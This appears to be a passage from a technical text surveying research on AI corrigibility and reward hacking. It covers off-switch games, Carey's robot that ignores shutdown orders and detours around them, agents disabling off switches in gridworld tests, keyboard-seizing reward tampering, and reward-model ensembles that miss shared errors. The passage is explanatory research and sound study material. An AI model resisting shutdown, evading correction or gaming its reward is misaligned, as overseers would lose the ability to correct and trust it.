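Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, extend the calculation to any belief and any error rates. Let $G$ be the average of $\max(U,0)$, which is what a perfect overseer would secure, and let $L$ be the average loss she would prevent. In the example these are 0.70 and 0.20. Suppose a real overseer wrongly vetoes a share $v$ of good actions and wrongly allows a share $m$ of bad ones, however much is at stake. Waiting then yields $(1-v)G-mL$ and acting at once yields $G-L$, so waiting is better when

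$$vG<(1-m)L$$

An overseer can make two mistakes: vetoing a good action or allowing a bad one. If she makes both equally often, waiting for her decision is better than acting without it as long as she errs less than 22% of the time. If she catches every bad action, waiting is better as long as she vetoes fewer than 28% of the good ones. If she allows every good action, waiting is never worse than acting, however many bad actions she misses, because the robot would have taken those anyway.

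People may make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the human allows an action with probability $1/(1+e^{-U/\kappa})$, where a larger $\kappa$ means noisier decisions. With a normal belief, waiting is then better than either alternative exactly when

$$\kappa<\frac{\sigma^2}{2|\mu|}$$

To see why, take a positive mean. The robot considers a value of $u$ to be $e^{2\mu u/\sigma^2}$ times as likely as a value of $-u$. When $\kappa=\sigma^2/2\mu$, the losses from wrongly vetoed actions worth $u$ cancel the savings from correctly vetoed actions worth $-u$, for every size $u$. In the example, the limit is $\kappa=1$, and an overseer at this limit is wrong 31% of the time. She can make more errors than the 22% above because hers are mostly about actions with values near zero.

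*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) reduces the game to the probability that the action is good and the probability that the human decides rationally. It also allows for an agent that must choose between its own judgement and the human's. If a good action gains as much as a bad one loses, an agent that favours acting should wait only if the human is more likely than the agent to be right.

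A robot that is certain of $U$ therefore gains nothing from an imperfect overseer. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a robot that estimates the human's utilities from preferences she has communicated. If she isn't fully rational, the robot will leave its switch working only if it is uncertain about her utilities. The paper concludes that developers should not build AI systems on learned models that ignore uncertainty.

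### Costs, delays and private information

Asking usually reduces the reward somewhat. In the example with a perfect overseer, asking stops being worthwhile if it reduces the reward by more than 0.20, or if the delay reduces the action's value by more than about 28%. Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave showed in 2022 that the main results of the off-switch game hold only if getting human feedback doesn't reduce the reward.

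Overconfidence is much more dangerous when deferring to the overseer slightly reduces the reward. Suppose the correct standard deviation is 1 but the robot believes it is 0.25. It values the overseer's veto at 0.002, so a reduction of 0.01 is enough to make it bypass the overseer and miss a gain of almost 0.20. A robot that believes the standard deviation is 2 would instead give up as much as 0.57 for a veto worth 0.20. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Making it more uncertain than that strengthened its incentive to wait but made it less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from.

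*The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the problem to many steps. At each step, an AI agent either acts or asks. From rewards, the agent can learn to ask about risky steps and handle safe ones itself. But if those rewards are wrong, it may learn to ask at the wrong times.

The overseer may also lack information that the agent has. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give the example of an assistant that has code for deleting a user's files. Only the user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code is the older or the newer type. All four combinations are equally likely:

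| | Older code | Newer code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits, the user's best response is to refuse on version 1.0, where the code is worth −1 on average, and agree on version 2.0, where it is worth 2, which yields 1 overall. If the assistant instead runs older code without asking and asks only about newer code, the yield is 1.75. So even with a perfectly rational user, it is sometimes best for the assistant to act without asking her.

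Garber and colleagues prove that an agent can always defer without loss to someone who knows everything it knows. When the human knows only some of what the agent knows, giving her more information can, surprisingly, mean that the agent does best by deferring less often. Full communication solves the problem. If the assistant could tell the user which type of code it had, she could approve only the two good combinations, and always waiting would yield 2.

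*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) studies a setting where only the human knows the reward and only the AI knows how reliable its proposal is. For example, a software agent that has read a codebase may know of failures that its supervisor can't see.

### When the agent's model of the reward is wrong

The off-switch game assumes that the robot has the right probabilities for $U$. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines what happens when those probabilities are wrong. Its robot receives an order at every step, uses the orders to estimate the weights in the human's reward function, and takes the action that is best according to its estimate.

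If the robot's model is correct and the human sometimes errs, the robot does better on average by acting on its posterior mean than by always obeying. A less reliable human leaves more room to improve on obedience in the long run, but the robot learns more slowly because her orders are weaker evidence.

In simulations with ten possible actions per step, Milli and colleagues gave a robot a reward model with too many or too few features. A robot with extra, irrelevant features was more obedient than it needed to be, but still did better than one that always obeyed. A robot with missing features was too disobedient and sometimes did worse than if it had always obeyed. Suppose a robot's model penalises distance and grass but leaves out lava. If the human orders a longer route that avoids lava but crosses at least as much grass, no weighting of distance and grass would make that route better,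 so the robot treats the order as a mistake.

Milli and colleagues use such failures as a warning sign. Their robot always obeys the first ten orders. For each one, it fits weights to that order alone and checks whether those weights make the ordered action the best one. They nearly always do when the robot has the right features. If the check often fails, the robot keeps obeying. This version did better than the original robot when features were missing and about as well when they weren't.

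Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that a system that can detect some kinds of model error may still resist correction when it has others. In his example, a robot can take a safe path worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, and the human knows which. In 10% of cases, a programmer has made a sign error, so the robot calculates that the risky path is worth either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so the robot takes the risky path whatever the human orders, and then ignores an order to shut down. It is still uncertain about the reward, but it places no value on listening to the human because no answer could change its decision.

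The faulty robot causes a loss of 50 in 5% of cases, which lowers the average by 2.5. The other 95% can add at most 1.9 to the average, so the human would do better not to use the robot at all. If its designers make it obey shutdown orders automatically, the average rises to 0.9. But a faulty robot that knows this may take a detour around the place where it can receive the order. Rewarding it for shutting down doesn't reliably help either. If the reward is large, even a working robot switches itself off. If the reward equals what the robot would have received by continuing, the result depends on whether the detour carries a slight penalty or a slight benefit.

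Carey therefore wants shutdown to depend on one small, verified component instead of a correct prior and reward model. *Human Control* (2023) lists conditions under which an agent that is uncertain about the reward will shut down when it should. They include that the human never requests an unnecessary shutdown and that the agent knows what she has observed, which would be hard to guarantee in practice.

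According to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), researchers disagree about whether ignoring a shutdown order from someone prone to error is desirable or a flaw. The answer should depend on the stakes. In Carey's example, obeying a mistaken order loses at most 2 units of utility, while ignoring a correct one loses 50, so obedience is better unless mistaken orders are more than 25 times as common as correct ones. When a small child presses the shutdown button in a moving car, ignoring it may be better, because the order may well be mistaken and obeying it may do more harm than ignoring it.

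### Attainable utility preservation

A correction helps only if the agent can still act on it. Suppose R3's probability in the four-plan table is 5%, so plan C has the highest average at 6.6 and plan B averages 6.1. The planner will learn which function is true after a month, and that month accounts for a tenth of each plan's value. If she can leave plan B but not plan C, she should start with B. Once she knows the true function, she can switch to the best plan for it, which averages 8.4. Her overall average is then 0.1 × 6.1 + 0.9 × 8.4 = 8.2.

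That calculation requires a list of candidate reward functions. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, propose a method called attainable utility preservation (AUP), which doesn't. The designer gives the agent its proxy reward $R$ and a set of auxiliary reward functions, which need not include the true one. The agent learns $Q_i(s,a)$, the highest return it could get on auxiliary function $i$ if it took action $a$ in state $s$ and pursued that function from then on. It compares this with the return available after doing nothing for one step, written $\varnothing$, and maximises

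$$R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i\bigl|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\bigr|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

Suppose there are three auxiliary functions, with attainable returns of 10, 8 and 12 if the agent does nothing. Pushing a crate into a corner changes them to 4, 8 and 9. The total change is 9 out of 30, so with $\lambda=0.67$ the penalty is $0.67 \times 9/30 \approx 0.20$. If each step around the crate changes the returns by a total of 0.3, the penalty is less than 0.01 per step, so a short detour is better.

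The penalty counts increases as well as decreases. If it counted only decreases, an agent about to be shut down could prevent the shutdown without penalty, since staying on only improves its prospects on the auxiliary functions.

Surprisingly, even randomly generated auxiliary functions can work. In the experiments, five were enough, each assigning a random reward between 0 and 1 to every state. One reason is that a state includes the positions of objects as well as the robot's, so once the crate is stuck in a corner, the robot can no longer reach any state with the crate elsewhere. If an action cuts off half of all states, each random function has a 50% chance of having its best state among them, and there is a 97% chance that at least one of the five does. The true reward is also likely to depend on some of the states that were cut off.

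Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five small grid worlds, each with a side effect that the proxy reward left out:

- **Options:** pushing a crate irreversibly into a corner.
- **Damage:** bumping into a person who is walking back and forth.
- **Correction:** disabling an off switch that would otherwise end the task after two steps.
- **Offset:** rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt for a reward, then putting it back so that it breaks.
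- **Interference:** stopping a pallet that is on its way to a person.

They compared AUP with an ordinary learner, with several variants of AUP and with relative reachability, an earlier method that penalises actions for making states harder to reach. The table shows which agents achieved the best possible outcome:

| | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
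| AUP with planning | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| AUP without a world model | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| AUP, compared with the starting state | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| AUP, compared with never having acted | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| AUP, decreases only | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Relative reachability | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Ordinary learner | no | no | no | yes | yes |

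The details of the formula are there to prevent two failures. If the agent compares the world with its starting state, it stops the pallet, because it treats any change as damage, even one it didn't cause. If the agent instead compares the world with what would have happened had it never acted, it collects its reward for saving the vase, then puts the vase back to avoid further penalties.

The version without a world model fails in Correction because the effect is delayed. With a discount factor of 0.996, avoiding shutdown is worth about 250 to an auxiliary function that rewards staying on. But the robot could do nothing now and disable the switch on the next step, so comparing one step at a time gives a penalty of only 1. The planning version compares outcomes several steps ahead, so its penalty reflects the full difference.

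It achieved its perfect score using a perfect model of tiny worlds, where no episode lasted longer than 20 steps. The penalty weight $\lambda$ also needs tuning. If it is above 1, the agent never reaches its goal in these worlds, because finishing the task also ends every auxiliary opportunity. The auxiliary functions can detect a harm only if it affects something in the agent's description of the state. If that description leaves out air quality, for example, no random function will protect it.

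### Pessimism with a mentor

An overseer's veto protects against a bad plan only if she recognises that the plan is bad. Cohen and Hutter (2020) point out in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* that she might not notice that an unfamiliar sequence of actions leads to disaster, even if she would never carry it out herself. Their agent therefore has a mentor who sometimes acts in its place.

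The agent considers many world models, each of which predicts the agent's observations and rewards after any sequence of actions. It updates the models' probabilities by Bayes' rule, then adds models to a list, most probable first, until the total probability of the listed models exceeds a threshold $\beta$. It follows the policy with the highest worst-case value over that list.

The four-plan table gives a simple illustration if we treat the three reward functions as world models. At $\beta=0.5$, the list contains only R1 and the agent picks plan C. At $\beta=0.85$, it contains R1 and R2, and the agent picks D. At $\beta=0.95$, it contains all three, and the agent picks A. A pessimistic agent like this would explore very little by itself, so it decides at each step whether to hand over to the mentor:

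1. It draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their current probabilities.
2. It calculates how well that mentor would do in that world, on a scale from 0 to 1.
3. It hands over if this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin. It also hands over if its own worst-case value is zero.

If the mentor's value is 0.7, the agent's is 0.4 and the margin is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 2, the agent hands over to the mentor 15% of the time. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of handing over tends to zero.

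Their safety theorem concerns an event $E$ that has never happened. With probability at least

$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{w_E}$$

the agent never causes $E$ for the first time, though the mentor might. Nobody has to describe $E$ to the agent, or even know in advance that it is possible. The proof uses a model that matches the real world until $E$ happens and then predicts zero reward forever, and $w_E$ is that model's initial probability. Until $E$ happens, the evidence fits this model exactly as well as it fits the truth. If $\beta$ is high enough, the model therefore probably stays on the list, so causing $E$ has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then either finds something better to do or hands over.

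The guarantee can require extreme pessimism. If $w_E$ is one in a thousand, a $\beta$ of 0.95 guarantees nothing, and a guarantee with 99% probability requires a $\beta$ of 0.99999. Letting the mentor act for a while first can help, because it raises the probability of both the true model and its pessimistic counterpart.

The agent can still outperform its mentor. Suppose the mentor tosses a fair coin at each step, and heads earns 1 while tails earns 0.5. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent chooses heads more than half the time in the long run, whatever its $\beta$. They also argue, though only informally, that it should outperform human mentors, since people often miss patterns in what they have seen.

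They also argue informally that pessimism discourages tampering with the reward. Suppose an operator types in the agent's reward. The reward might be the number typed under one model and the operator's satisfaction under another. An agent that maximised its expected reward might seize the keyboard to find out which model is right. A pessimistic agent that considers both models would value that plan no higher than the second model's estimate, which is presumably very low.

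With a rich class of models, this agent would need far too much computation to update its probabilities and find the best worst-case policy, so Cohen and Hutter present it as an ideal for practical methods to approximate. Their performance results hold only in the limit, with no bound on how long the agent takes to match its mentor, and they require the true world model to be in the agent's class.

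The safety theorem covers only unprecedented events. If an agent learned from the health system's records how to allocate extra care, it could keep passing over sicker Black patients, and the theorem would not apply because this has happened before.

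## Testing a choice before and after it is made

An agent that learns from past practice can keep repeating a mistake until someone checks its proxy. A planner can make some checks before she acts, using her own table of scores or a second evaluator. She can make others only after she knows how earlier choices turned out.

### How far the reward must change before the choice does

In a sensitivity analysis, the planner works out how much a reward would have to change before she would choose differently. Plan B has the highest average in the four-plan table, at 5.8. If she changes one score at a time, another plan catches up at these values:

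| Score | In the table | Value at which another plan draws level | Plan that draws level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan B under R1 | 7 | 6.67 | D |
| Plan B under R3 | 1 | −1 | D |
| Plan C under R3 | −20 | −14 | C |
| Plan A under R3 | 4 | 22 | A |

A small error could make D better than B, but then the two plans would be almost equally good. The third row is more useful. The planner only has to know whether plan C's harm under R3 would be worse than −14, not exactly how bad it would be.

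For larger problems, researchers at the RAND Corporation developed a method called robust decision-making. Analysts simulate a plan many times under different assumptions and mark the runs in which it does badly. They then use statistical methods to summarize what those runs have in common. A water company might learn that its plan fails mainly when rainfall drops and a recycling plant opens late.

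A wide margin doesn't show that a choice is safe. Under the proxy R1, plan C leads by 3 points, but only because R1 leaves out the harm. The planner can still use the margin by asking whether R1 omits any harm from plan C worth more than 3 points, which would change her choice.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* applies sensitivity analysis to trained agents. It measures the smallest change in reward that would make an action look worse, rather than better, than the agent's usual behaviour. The result is hard to interpret because the paper reports that its own method withstands larger changes than a standard one, but also that the standard method has the larger margin.

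### An evaluator kept out of the optimisation

The planner can also have her chosen option scored by an evaluator that wasn't used to choose it. If the first evaluator's errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1, the optimizer's curse means that the highest-scoring of ten equally good options is overrated by 1.54 on average. If the second evaluator's errors have the same standard deviation and a correlation of $\rho$ with the first's, its score for that option is too high by $1.54\rho$ on average.

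A second evaluator whose errors are independent of the first's is right on average, but one whose errors have a correlation of 0.56 with the first's still scores the choice 0.86 too high. The two scores then differ by 0.68, which is less than half of the first score's overestimate of 1.54.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, showed how easily evaluators come to share errors. They pretrained five copies of a language model at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting values and the sample of text the model sees. For each task, they then fine-tuned each copy five times as a reward model, which gave 25 reward models per size.

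On ordinary test data, the 25 models were about equally accurate. For summaries of Reddit posts, the largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time. Models from the same pretraining run as the one that picked an answer rated that answer higher than other models did.

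The evaluator's training data also mattered. Eisenstein and colleagues judged their final systems with a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, and with PaLM 2, a language model not trained on those data. PaLM 2 detected more over-optimisation. A developer who had used only the larger reward model would have thought the systems were better than they were.

### Disagreement among reward models

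If several reward models make different mistakes, their disagreement can warn of an error before anyone measures the true reward. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested three ways of combining five models:

- take the average score;
- take the lowest score;
- take the average and subtract a multiple of the variance.

Suppose the five models score one answer 4, 4, 4, 4 and 14, and all score another answer 5. The first answer has the higher average, 6, because one model overrates it. But its lowest score is 4, and its average minus half the variance is 6 − 8 = −2. The second answer gets 5 on both measures, so both cautious rules pick it.

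Coste and colleagues used the same set-up as Gao, Schulman and Hilton, with a 7-billion-parameter model as the "gold" reward and much smaller models as proxies. In some runs, they also reversed 25% of the training labels to imitate disagreement among human raters. The five models in each ensemble differed only in their random seeds. With best-of-$n$ sampling and $n$ up to 12,500, the ensembles raised the final gold reward by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones, compared with the average single model. The two cautious rules showed no over-optimisation, but averaging led to some when the labels were noisy.

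In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation on their own and prevented it when combined with a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01. A single reward model needed a KL penalty with a weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered performance. Disagreement among the reward models also worked as a warning sign during training. With noisy labels, the variance among the five models grew about 2.5 times when the agent maximised their average, but only about 20% when the agent was penalised for variance.

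Eisenstein and colleagues reported less encouraging results. Ensembles of five helped, especially when the members came from different pretraining runs. In best-of-$n$ tests on Reddit summaries, the larger reward model scored the selected summary above one from the original system 90% of the time for ensembles from different pretraining runs, 87.3% for ensembles that shared a pretraining run, and 85.3% for single models.

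But they also found five kinds of reward hacking that the ensembles didn't prevent. Lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the chatbot's preference data, but roughly 50% of the chatbot's answers after training with an ensemble. Summaries from models trained for quality doubled in length, while those from models trained for factual accuracy became short and left out numbers. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these changes, so there was no disagreement to penalise.

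The difference between the two studies probably comes partly from their data. In Coste and colleagues' study, the gold model both labelled the data and judged the results, which meant that much of the error the ensembles had to correct for was random. Eisenstein and colleagues used real human preferences, which slightly favoured longer summaries, and all their models exaggerated this preference.

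### How much agreement is worth

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain mathematically why disagreement can't reveal a shared error. Suppose each of $J$ evaluators has an error $c+u_j$, where $c$ is common to all of them and the $u_j$ are independent. Then

$$\text{variance of the average's error}=\mathrm{Var}(c)+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J},\qquad \text{average disagreement}=\frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u)$$

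The shared error $c$ doesn't appear in the formula for disagreement. If five evaluators have a shared error variance of 4 and an individual error variance of 1, the error of their average has a variance of 4.2 and their disagreement is 0.8. If another five have no shared error and an individual error variance of 5, the error of their average has a variance of 1 and their disagreement is 4. The second group disagrees five times as much, but its average is far more accurate.

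Scores alone cannot reveal an error that all the evaluators share. If five evaluators all give a plan 7, it may be worth 7, or it may be worth 2 and all five scores may be 5 points too high. To tell which, the planner needs outside evidence, which Afrin and Shihab call an anchor. They warn that noise in the anchor looks exactly like an error shared by all the evaluators. They propose measuring the evaluators' errors against two anchors whose own errors are independent, such as an exact automatic check and a separate judge. The covariance between the two sets of measured errors then leaves out the noise in both anchors.

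Recent measurements suggest that shared errors are common. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had language models judge which of two answers was better. They used five small models, each with two styles of instruction, to make ten judges. The average correlation $\bar\rho$ between two judges' errors was 0.206, so the effective number of independent judges was

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}=\frac{10}{1+9\times 0.206}\approx 3.5$$

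More accurate judges shared even more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so the three were worth about 1.4 independent judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) had also found higher correlations among accurate models and among models from the same developer. Among the leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested, the average correlation was 0.42 across companies and 0.40 among three Gemini models, so using different developers barely helped.

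Ignoring errors that judges share can change a conclusion. In 28% of one set of simulated comparisons, the difference between two sets of answers was statistically significant only when the test treated every judge's vote as separate evidence.

Mixing strong and weak judges raised the effective number to 3.8, but this didn't always make the majority more accurate. On one dataset, the mixed group was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong answer.

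### Discounting uncertain rewards

Some methods build uncertainty into the agent's decisions instead of using it only as a warning. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting* divides an action's estimated value $\mu$ by a number that grows with two kinds of disagreement:

$$J=\frac{\mu}{1+\lambda(\alpha\sigma_m+\beta\sigma_h)}$$

Here $\sigma_m$ is the standard deviation among the agent's own value estimates, and $\sigma_h$ is the standard deviation among human ratings of the reward. The experiments mostly used $\lambda=2$ and $\alpha=\beta=0.5$, so the divisor was $1+\sigma_m+\sigma_h$. An action with an estimate of 12 and both deviations at 0.6 scores 12/2.2 = 5.5. An action with an estimate of 8 and both deviations at 0.1 scores 8/1.2 = 6.7, so the agent prefers the second action.

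The formula goes wrong when values are negative. If the two estimates were −12 and −8, the scores would be −5.5 and −6.7, and the agent would choose the action that is both worse and more uncertain. Subtracting a margin, as a lower confidence bound does, avoids this problem.

The author, Disha Singha, tested the method in small grid worlds and in two simulated walking tasks, Hopper and Walker2d. The grids contained traps with a proxy reward of 4 but a bad true reward. These are the results for the smallest grid:

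| | Ordinary learner | With discounting |
|---|---|---|
| Trap visits per episode | 16.2 | 0 |
| Proxy return | 57.8 | 9.1 |
| True return | −19.8 | −4.0 |

The agent gave up 84% of its proxy return and did better on the true reward. Both kinds of disagreement contributed to the improvement. The agent made 4 trap visits with discounting based only on its own disagreement, and 9 with discounting based only on the human ratings. It made 13.5 when both were measured but no discount was applied.

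Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. Each step reduces the return by 0.1 and an episode lasts at most 40 steps, so a true return of −4.0 is what an agent would get by wandering until time ran out, whereas a proxy return of 9.1 is about what it would get by walking straight to the goal, which is worth 10. The paper also gives the gap between the two returns as 3.2, although 9.1 − (−4.0) is 13.1. For the largest grid, one table lists 274 trap visits by the new method and another lists 10, both for the last 100 episodes.

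The walking results are even harder to judge. In Walker2d, ordinary agents reached returns of about 350, while agents trained with the new method stayed near 110, about the same as a reference policy trained to avoid jerky movements. The paper treats the higher returns as exploitation of the simulator, but an agent that learned less well could also end up near 110.

The method depends on disagreement being larger where the reward error is larger, but the experiments don't test this. The human raters were simulated, and the least reliable one was programmed to be five times as noisy at the traps as elsewhere. The agent's own disagreement tended to fade as it gained experience, so the lasting warning came from the simulated ratings. If all the raters had given the traps the same high ratings, that warning would have disappeared.

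A fair test would measure the true reward for a sample of actions and check whether the errors are larger where the disagreement is larger. The sample should include actions the agent favours after optimisation, because errors matter most there. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2022 study in which Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving found only a weak relation between a language reward model's estimated uncertainty and its actual error.

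### Comparing predictions with results

Once a planner has made many similar choices, she can compare what she predicted with what she got. Suppose her chosen options had an average prediction of 12 and an average result of 8, and all the options in the pool, including those she rejected, average 5. If every estimate had the same amount of noise, the record implies a shrinkage weight of

$$w=\frac{8-5}{12-5}=\frac37\approx 0.43$$

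She should therefore keep three-sevenths of the distance between a new estimate and 5. An estimate of 19 becomes 5 + 3/7 × 14 = 11.

The averages alone don't prove that noise caused the shortfall, since they would be the same if the estimates had no noise and every one was 4 points too high. She can distinguish the two causes by comparing choices with different estimates. If the cause is noise, projects with an estimate of 19 should average 11. If every estimate is 4 points too high, they should average 15. When some studies are more precise than others, she should audit them separately, since a single weight for all of them would correct the precise estimates too much and the noisy ones too little.

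A short record gives only a rough estimate of the weight $w$. If individual results vary around their average with a standard deviation of 6, the average of 36 results has a standard error of 1. The 95% range for $w$ then runs from about 0.15 to 0.71, even if the planner knows the other two averages exactly. After 900 choices, it runs from about 0.37 to 0.48.

### What an audit can miss

The results may also come from a proxy. If they leave out the same harm as the predictions, comparing the two can't reveal it. This is how the health system's cost score passed a check against actual costs.

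Short records also tend to miss rare disasters. Suppose a type of project usually earns 10 but has a 3% chance of losing 1,000. Its average value is 0.97 × 10 − 0.03 × 1,000 = −20.3, yet about one planner in twenty would see a hundred successes in a row. After a hundred independent choices without a disaster, a planner can rule out only disaster rates above about 3% with 95% confidence. For rarer disasters, she has to rely on engineering analysis, simulations or the records of other organisations.

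A test becomes less reliable each time someone uses it to choose. Suppose a developer trains 20 equally good systems and keeps the one that scores highest with a held-out evaluator. If the evaluator's errors have a standard deviation of 1, the winning score is about 1.9 too high on average. Choosing this way makes the evaluator part of the optimisation, even though no system was trained directly on its scores. Coste and colleagues did something similar in their main reinforcement learning comparison, where they chose each method's KL penalty by the final gold reward it produced.

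*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a related tension in training language models, where developers estimate the objective from data and then optimise it adaptively. Afrin and Shihab prove limits on how far a search can inflate an evaluator's score, even when the search responds to earlier scores. Their proof assumes that the evaluator's errors remain unbiased and no more variable, given everything the search has already seen. A search that keeps exploiting a weakness it has found would violate that assumption.

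Further training can also make an old test result misleading. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that training a model cautiously on fixed data can worsen reward hacking when the model later learns from new experience. A developer therefore has to test the model again after this later training. She can reserve one evaluator for the final check, but if the model fails and she uses the result to revise it, she needs one she hasn't used for the next version.
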